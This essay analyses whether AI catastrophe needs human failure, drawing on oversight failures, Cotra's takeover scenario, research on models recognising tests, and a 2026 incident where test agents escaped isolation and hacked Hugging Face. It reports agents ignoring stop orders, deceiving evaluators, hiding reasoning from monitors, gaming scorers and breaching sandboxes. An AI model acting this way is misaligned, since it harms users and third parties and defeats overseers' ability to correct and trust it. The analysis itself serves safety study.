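Hoffmann also found that harm has so far been only weakly related to model capability. Many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. This somewhat supports the idea that people can do plenty of damage with mediocre AI, but the evidence is limited because courts, hospitals and police forces have had years to misapply simple systems, and none of the incidents came close to catastrophe.

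### People who check a machine's work

Operators often try to guard against a system's mistakes by leaving the final decision to a person. One of Hoffmann's cases shows how little this can achieve. Applicants for some British visas had to take an English test run by the organisation ETS. To catch candidates who had paid someone else to sit the test, ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid.

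Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable. The British government cancelled thousands of visas based on these results and began deporting people.

A flag from that software carried almost no information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged candidate cheated is

P(cheated | flagged) = P(flagged | cheated) × P(cheated) / P(flagged).

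P(flagged | cheated) can't be more than 1, and P(flagged) was 0.97, so a flag could multiply the probability of cheating by at most 1/0.97, or about 1.03. If 20% of all candidates had cheated, at most 20.6% of the flagged ones had, so the reviewers needed to rely almost entirely on what they heard themselves.

Hoffmann thinks two biases probably influenced the reviewers. *Automation bias* is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. Hoffmann infers this from the result, and it isn't clear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. But either bias would also explain why requiring two people to agree didn't help much, since both started from the same flag and so had a reason to make the same mistake.

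Having more time to consider a program's advice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Maas treated sentencing software as relatively safe because a judge can consider its advice before acting on it. Hoffmann describes COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. After an appeal reduced one defendant's sentence, the judge admitted that the COMPAS score had contributed to the original, harsher sentence.

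People can also have good reasons to defer to a machine they don't trust. A tool called NarxCare scores American patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says doctors should use the score only to inform their decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore follow the scores out of caution, and some patients in severe pain can't get the medicine they need.

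Driver-assistance systems are even harder to supervise. The driver has to watch while the car drives itself and stay ready to take over, but people are bad at watching passively for long periods. The US road safety agency calls this problem "automation complacency" and attributes part of it to poor design by manufacturers. In many of the crashes it investigated, the car handed over control less than a second before impact. Even an alert driver might crash with so little warning, so it would be odd to blame such a crash on carelessness.

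Training may help less than expected. Hoffmann reports research in which people who knew little about AI relied on its advice too much, while people who knew more distrusted it too much and made less accurate decisions as a result. Explanations of the machine's reasoning can help people judge its advice, but they have sometimes made these biases worse.

These examples show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. Hoffmann studied cases in which harm occurred, and incident databases don't usually include mistakes that reviewers quietly catch.

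### Why approvers stop reading

A person supervising AI agents may have to approve hundreds of actions, nearly all of them harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that such a person would start approving actions without checking them. A simple calculation suggests that the person might even be right to do so.

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent proposes would do harm, and a proper check takes two minutes. A user who checks every action spends about 33 hours for each harmful one caught. If a harmful action would lose the user less than 33 hours' work, it makes sense for the user to approve everything unread.

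If the developer makes the agent ten times as reliable, catching one harmful action takes about 333 hours of checking, so even a conscientious user has more reason to stop. If people respond by using the agent ten times as much, the number of harmful actions stays the same, but fewer people check for them. The calculation also includes only harm to the user, and users may well ignore harm to others too.

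The numbers are invented, and people don't calculate how closely to read. Their attention fades even when checking is worth the effort. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that people can't reliably find faults in software if they have to watch for them constantly, or reliably judge reports of possible faults if they get too many false alarms. Glyph would leave repetitive checks to automated tools. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it agrees with what investigators found about drivers.

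It is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether people are checking. A user who approves 999 requests in 1,000 may have read none of them, or may have read them all and found the only bad one. Other simple measures have the same problem. If a software team produces twice as much code with an AI agent but accepts and later reverses the same share of changes as before, its reviewers may be keeping up, or they may be reading less while the agent makes fewer mistakes. Reversals also reflect only the faults somebody has noticed, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. A better test would hide known errors among the requests and count how many reviewers catch.

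### An alignment director's inbox

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this kind of mistake. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes rapid adoption of OpenClaw after its release in November 2025.

Yue posted an account of the incident on the social network X, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. She told the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. At 6 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she ordered it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to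 her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of messages before she shut down the processes on the computer.

Yue blamed the size of the inbox. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so in a long session it may have to replace the earlier part with a summary. She said the agent lost her instruction when it did this. Beforehand, she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

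The evidence comes almost entirely from Yue. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to her inbox, as it notes in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is more cautious than the headlines, recording only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. Still, people seldom invent stories that make them look bad at their jobs, and her screenshot shows the orders to stop.

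Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident, but she had taken more care than many users would. She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it through small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is the gradual handover that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to keep people safe. It failed because the real inbox differed from the test one in a way she didn't know mattered.

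Yue's instruction to wait and her orders to stop were messages to the agent, so they could protect her inbox only if the agent followed them. Shutting down the program on the computer worked, and it didn't depend on whether the agent followed instructions. A more careful user might have denied the agent permission to delete anything in the inbox.

### Negligence and normal performance

Under the common-practice standard, a person's conduct is normal rather than negligent if a competent colleague with the same information, workload and time would probably have done the same.

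Yue passes, because most people would trust an agent after weeks of good results. The driver who gets less than a second's notice passes easily. The ETS reviewers probably pass too, because they saw one flagged recording at a time and had no obvious way of knowing how many others the software had flagged.

The low-competence post lists several incidents that it calls "extremely dumb", but some of them came from ordinary behavior. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the reward signal that was training a model. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. Programmers often get a sign wrong, and people have to sleep. At Meta, an AI agent posted an answer without approval, and an employee who followed its bad advice caused a serious security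 incident. Acting on a colleague's plausible answer is normal in most offices, and people may treat an agent's answer the same way.

Other conduct is harder to excuse. Somebody at ETS could have found the 97% figure with a single division, and a competent manager would have stopped the process on seeing it. In Arkansas, a program that set hours of home care for disabled people made errors that affected more than 19% of them. Hoffmann reports that people complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the software company found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to look. Reviewers can miss a single error through ordinary inattention, but ignoring repeated complaints for that long is negligence, unless most agencies would have done the same.

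Much of what looks like carelessness is how people normally behave. They lose concentration, trust systems that have worked before, and defer to a score when they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with it. A safeguard that depends on people not doing these things can fail even when everyone is as careful as people usually are. The safeguard's designer may be at fault, but in that case a single decision by a developer can weaken the supervision of every copy of its product.

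Normal weaknesses can also make many supervisors fail at the same time, because people everywhere share them. Suppose forty grain firms each employ someone to approve the software's orders. If all forty approvers have watched it make good decisions for two years, most of them will probably have stopped reading the orders closely by the time a bad harvest comes.

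## Could careful developers still lose control of an AI system?

On the hard-problem position, a company with attentive approvers could run every test its competitors run, fix every fault it finds, and still release a system that later acts against it. People judge AI systems mainly by how they behave, and a capable system could behave well for the wrong reasons. If this position is right, a catastrophe could begin with a developer who met the common-practice standard.

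### Rewarding a good impression

Suppose the developer trains the grain-buying software on scores from raters who read its reports but can't visit the warehouses. In a bad year, a report that plays down the shortage may score higher than an honest one, and each high score makes similar reports more likely. Raters mark down the false reports they catch, so training discourages errors they can detect. That could make the software accurate everywhere, or accurate only where someone can check.

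In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra applies the same reasoning to a far more capable system. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. People reward Alex for work they judge to be good, on tasks from mathematics to business advice. Cotra expects this training to make Alex a skilled planner that understands how Magma trains it and what its raters are like. Alex would then earn the most reward by looking safe at all times and deceiving people whenever that raises its reward, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game".

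Eventually, Magma's researchers can't devise a test in which Alex behaves badly. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex, which change the world faster than people can follow. Cotra argues that seizing control then becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards or achieve most other goals.

Ajeya Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build models that could defeat humanity, training with human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce such models, and the companies take only the most obvious precautions. She finds the second assumption plausible, but adopts the other two only to see what would happen without further precautions. Joseph Carlsmith considered a similar difficulty. His third premise is that it would be much harder to build AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.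 He thought this less likely than not.

### What a passed test tells the developer

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, names two reasons why a good test result might mislead. He calls the first the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while winning the Tour de France seven times. Investigators later concluded that Armstrong had used banned drugs throughout his career. The second is the King Lear problem, after the king whose two daughters were loving until he gave them his kingdom. A developer likewise can't run a clean test of what a system would do with real power, because the developer still has the power during the test.

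Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Sixty are trustworthy, 30 misbehave in tests, and 10 misbehave only when nobody is checking. Throwing away the 30 that fail cuts the untrustworthy share from 40% to about 14%, or 10 of the remaining 70. But more tests of the same kind can't reduce it further, because those 10 models pass all of them.

Suppose the developer retrains the 30 failures instead of discarding them. If retraining fixes half of them and only teaches the other half to hide the fault, all 100 models pass and 25 of them are untrustworthy, which is worse than discarding the failures. Retraining is better only if fewer than one in seven of the retrained models learn to hide the fault. The developer can't find out how many do, because they pass the same tests as the models that were fixed.

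Karnofsky illustrates this disagreement with an imagined debate at an AI company. One speaker points to a chart showing worrying incidents becoming rarer as the models become more powerful. The other replies that the models may be getting better at avoiding detection. The chart would look the same whether the models were becoming safer or getting better at avoiding detection. The first speaker asks for evidence of danger, the second asks for evidence of safety, and neither has evidence that would persuade the other.

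The argument doesn't show that the untrustworthy models exist, because a developer whose 70 passing models were all trustworthy would see the same test results. Karnofsky accepts this and says his case for concern isn't "anywhere near watertight". Training by trial and error may work as intended, especially if people avoid mistakes in their feedback.

### How careful is each scenario's developer?

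Scenarios in which developers lose control of an AI system differ widely in how careful the developers are, and only some of these scenarios count against the view that catastrophe requires a chain of human failures.

Karnofsky assumes the least care. In his scenario, the world does little to prepare, although companies test their products and fix the faults they find because unsafe products don't sell. Later the warnings become hard to miss, as when an AI system steals a huge sum from a bank after other AI systems there have disabled the bank's security. Companies carry on because their competitors would otherwise overtake them. This is clearly a failure by the coordination standard, and it meets the common-practice standard only because every leading company behaves the same way. One speaker in Karnofsky's debate asks for at least the precautions people take with nuclear weapons, and these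 companies would fail that test.

Cotra's Magma is more conscientious. It wants Alex not to lie, steal or break the law, and after each repair it checks the model on examples kept out of training. Cotra says companies were already making commercial products safer in broadly this way, so Magma met the common-practice standard of 2022, though it might not meet that of 2026. She leaves out methods that were then unproven, such as giving feedback on a model's internal workings. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 the company was monitoring everything that models of this class did in internal use, including their written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. If OpenAI's competitors do the same, a company that did only what Magma does would now be careless. Cotra's story therefore shows how ordinary care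 could fail, but not whether greater care would succeed.

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, takes many more precautions. It has a safety team, a written alignment plan, traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and older models that check the work of newer ones. After months of tests on a model called Agent-3, the company still cannot tell whether it has absorbed its instructions properly or is waiting for a better moment to misbehave. The next model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and Agent-3 finds signs of this. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide.

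The story then splits. In one ending, which the same AI Futures Project team recaps in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the team's later work, summarise the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. So the technical problem leaves the committee in doubt, but the outcome depends on how people respond. In this respect *AI 2027* is closer to the likely-chain position than it first appears.

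OpenBrain's conduct also shows how little a company can have to do to meet the house-rules standard. The company has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but its definition of deployment excludes internal use, so it keeps its promise while telling the institute nothing about models it uses only internally. The common-practice standard is hard to apply because almost no other company is comparable to OpenBrain. Both governments fail the coordination standard.

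The team behind *AI 2027* evidently believes that careful, competent developers could solve alignment if they had enough time. In July 2026 it called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has superintelligence arriving in 2040, after what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a cautious decade spent solving alignment.

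In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they're right, the most careful company in the world could obey its own rules, outdo its competitors and still cause the disaster. That would count as a human failure only by the coordination standard, because a well-coordinated society wouldn't have let anyone try.

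If true, this claim would be the clearest counterexample to the stacked-failure view, but it goes far beyond what Cotra's mechanism can support. The mechanism gives a reason why training might produce an untrustworthy system and explains why tests might not reveal it. It doesn't show that every superintelligence trained this way would be untrustworthy.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that companies would blunder even if the technical problem were solvable, because cutting corners often gives them a competitive advantage. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and Boeing's managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX, yet both companies are still very large. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse even Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them. Changing a rule before breaking it doesn't strictly count as a failure by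 the house-rules standard. This second argument is about incompetence, so it supports the likely-chain position and doesn't help show that careful people would fail.

### Can models recognise a test?

If an AI system can tell when it is being tested, it can behave well during tests and badly at other times. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

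In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for this ability inside six open-weight models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, describing the other party as a real user in one prompt and as an AI evaluator in the other. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two as a scale from "real use" to "test", then scored real conversations and questions from an honesty test on it. In each model's best-performing layer, a randomly chosen test question would score as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

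The models' answers seldom mentioned the difference. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to the honesty test's questions, and another AI system checked them for signs of test awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained none. The internal signal was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test. A developer who searched a model's writing for such remarks could therefore badly underestimate how often the model detects the difference.

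This is not evidence of deception, for two reasons. First, real conversations and test questions differ in style as well as purpose, so the scale may partly measure style. Second, a model that knows it is being tested can still behave the same way outside the test, and Heidari and colleagues measured whether the models talked about being tested, not whether they behaved worse when nobody seemed to be testing them.

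But models recognizing tests is already a practical problem for evaluators. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document about a leading model. An outside evaluator declined to assess the model for alignment because it had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable.

Tests can also miss a problem even when no model is hiding it. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests specifically for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This suggests that the earlier tests didn't include a situation that would bring out the behaviour, though the models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Either way, a developer with a large testing programme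 had released models with a serious fault it didn't know about. Whether Anthropic fell below common practice depends on whether its competitors' tests would have found the fault.

### Astra's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read this text, usually with the help of another AI system, to look for bad intentions. The text gives them evidence besides behaviour, which the test results above did not provide. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up this evidence by letting its models reason in a form that people can't read. The scenario adds that the story would be more optimistic if the models kept reasoning mostly in honest English.

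OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes Astra's safety documentation as calling this a "substantial decrease". Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

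OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, the lower count could mean that Astra behaves better, that it is harder to monitor, or both.

The case for better behaviour is still stronger. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic office settings, and a monitor can often detect such failures from a model's actions. But the improvement doesn't make up for the lost evidence, because developers will need that evidence most if a later model tries to hide something.

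Astra's design could also change the common-practice standard. It uses a looped transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers several times before it produces text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" check, according to Gizmodo. If the whole industry gives up that check, a developer who can't read its model's reasoning will still meet the common-practice standard.

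### Ten faults that AI researchers repaired

The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from an August 2026 study in which AI systems did the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours.

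Three to five published tests measured each fault. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 85% on a test would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

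The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up in longer conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the fault. These results weaken the objection that a repair only teaches a model to pass one test.

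The comparison with people is less impressive than the headline figures. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average proposal from six experienced researchers. But Anthropic says the agents' method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

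Another experiment is closer to the situation that worries Cotra, because a weaker model had to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more alert to being tested, a sensible precaution against the problem Heidari and colleagues studied. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, so the figures may overstate how well its method worked.

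Chen and colleagues chose faults that people already know how to measure, partly because automated research is safer when a test can show whether a repair works. They defined deception as a model saying something it knows to be false when put under pressure. They didn't study models that behave well throughout testing and badly later, or check whether the repairs would survive long further training on other tasks. For all ten faults, the repaired models followed instructions somewhat less well. Other side effects could have been missed, because the check for lost ability couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 points.

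The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most of them because an agent had re-run the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

The study is strong evidence that known, measurable faults are becoming cheap to repair, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. It is therefore also evidence that alignment research can make progress with present methods. It is much weaker evidence about faults that no test reveals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that supervising systems smarter than people is a separate research problem.

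### Finding, fixing and withholding

Even without a test that proves a system safe, optimists can reply that developers will find faults in weak systems, learn from them, and hold back any model they don't trust. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that a significant part of its internal work with Astra would stay paused until it met stricter security requirements. Time also helps. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Problem* guesses that three years of work with nearly human-level systems, before anyone built a superintelligence, would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third.

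Pessimists answer that learning from failures works only while people can detect the faults and survive the first serious failure. Aircraft engineers can learn from crashes because investigators are still alive to study the wreckage. If an AI system waits until it can't be stopped before misbehaving, its developers may see no smaller failures first, and they won't be able to withdraw it afterwards.

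Developers might respond badly even to a takeover attempt they survive. Cotra expects that if Alex tried to seize control and Magma stopped it, Magma would penalise the attempt in training and carry on, which would probably make Alex more patient. The optimist can reply that Magma should discard the model. The earlier arithmetic supports this, since discarding a faulty model is safer than a repair that may only hide the fault. The safety team in *AI 2027* similarly asks OpenBrain to return to an older model and design a more transparent one.

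However, discarding a model can waste months of work, and developers normally repair it instead. A company that finds a fault, retrains the model and releases it once it passes every test has done what competent developers do. If retraining only hid the fault, the company has made a terrible mistake while still meeting the common-practice standard.

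## What did the 2026 Hugging Face break-in show about human failure?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI later published a timeline of what its staff had noticed and decided in the weeks before, so we can judge each decision separately. Some commentators read it as a series of ordinary corporate failures. Others, including OpenAI, put more weight on the models' behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to control reliably.

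### Nine weeks of decisions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

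By OpenAI's account, the trouble began during training in May, when some tasks depended on files that agents couldn't reach. Agents looking for a workaround left notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around that date an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of that forbidden access. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stopped the work.

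On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the internal service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to the test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Agents kept using the service heavily until it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and reported the weakness to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

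On 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged new activity, this time against OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

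OpenAI reported shutting down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the main one. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### What outsiders could check

Almost everything known about these human decisions comes from OpenAI. The main independent investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work at OpenAI. The period they agreed to study began on 26 June, so it excluded the May warning. Almost all their data came from 7 July or later, so they had little material for checking the account of 27 June.

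They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. How the behaviour arose in training was also out of scope. These are most of the questions an investigator would need to answer to decide whether people had failed.

Their account of what the agents did is based on much more evidence, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. That was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

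OpenAI and the independent investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The investigators say the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate.

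*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues counted them on the second board between 8 and 13 July. The staff on call in June may therefore have seen something much smaller, which makes their advice easier to understand.

### The case against OpenAI

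Nguyen and colleagues summarise a report they wrote for Princeton about "AI model hazards", their term for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They describe a 64-day sequence of such failures, from the warning on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July. They object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned", because investigators who start from the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it.

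OpenAI had 46 days to prevent the break-in, not 64, since the attack on Hugging Face began on day 46 and was over by day 48. That is still a long time, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar case when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A court has yet to test these allegations.

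Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, identified a more specific mistake. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Alabi thought OpenAI had relied on a single judgement of the model's intent, made at the start of the test, when it should have judged intent again with each new ability. OpenAI's later account partly supports him. Its staff had reason to reassess the agents on 27 June and again on 5 July, but they seem to have treated both events mainly as security problems.

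OpenAI may have had other warnings. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that people had told the company its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Neither claim shows that the staff who made the decisions in June and July had heard the warnings.

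### The case that the models were the problem

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Clearer instructions probably wouldn't have stopped the agents. Their instructions already clearly limited them to one particular weakness in each target program and warned that any other approach would fail the test. In an independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly took part.

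In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls it an open secret that people in the industry had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. Researchers who spoke to Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also thought that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

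But if developers expected agents to break out of tests, OpenAI had more reason to act on the June alert. A company can postpone a test even if it doesn't know how to stop a model from cheating. Toner wants outside oversight of what AI companies do internally, like the oversight of laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, and she doesn't offer the industry's ignorance as an excuse.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. None of these should have been a complete surprise by 7 July. The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and its staff had noticed agents using a message board in May and again in June.

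Nor were the three independent. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group therefore came up about 47 times as often as one of the other 700:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents with hopeless tasks kept looking for a way out, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board. The events happened together largely because one led to another.

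### Would a different decision have stopped it?

For each decision, the questions are which standard it fell below and whether a better choice would have prevented the break-in. The answers below are judgements, because much depends on what staff knew at the time.

| Decision or omission | Below common practice? | Would a better choice have stopped the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking no reported action on the warning of about 26 May | Unclear | Possibly |
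| Letting the test run continue on 27 June | Probably | Only if a fuller investigation had followed |
| Resuming tests on 7 July | Probably | Yes, though perhaps only for a time |
| Not monitoring the agents' reasoning from 8 July | Unclear | Probably, if staff had acted on the alert |
| Shutting the models down in stages from 20 to 29 July | Unclear | No, the break-in was already over |

All five fall short of the coordination standard. Very few of them probably fall short of the house-rules standard, because OpenAI seems to have had no detailed rules for this kind of behaviour. It began writing a procedure for escalating and responding to misalignment after the break-in.

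The May warning may have been the best chance to change the model itself. The agents that built the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the forbidden internet access were available. If OpenAI had closed both in May, the model might not have learned to use them. But OpenAI also found agents improvising ways to communicate in other training runs, so the model could have learned this behavior elsewhere.

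By 27 June the responders had found agents communicating with one another, which the test did not require. A competent security team would probably have stopped the run to find out why. The staff on call may have thought that a hacking test was bound to set off security alarms, which would have been a reasonable first guess about the alarms but would not have explained the communication.

Stopping it wouldn't have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked the company came from later runs and escaped by a different route. A proper investigation might have helped more, because the people responsible for incident response would have learned about the message board before the tests resumed. The information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it, as with the warning that stalled at Babcock and Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident.

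The decision to resume the tests on 7 July is the hardest to defend. If OpenAI had kept them switched off, there would have been no agents to attack Hugging Face that week. The responders had done sensible work in two days, and companies normally go back to work after removing a human intruder and repairing the damage. But restarting the test more or less let the intruder back in. The repairs kept the agents off the internet for about a day. A delay would have prevented the break-in for good only if OpenAI had used the time to isolate the agents properly.

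Monitoring was the other obvious gap. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research work like this. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

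An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, though, and in June staff had already let a run continue after an alert. OpenAI's new procedure changes the default from continuing to pausing. If the teams that receive a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work.

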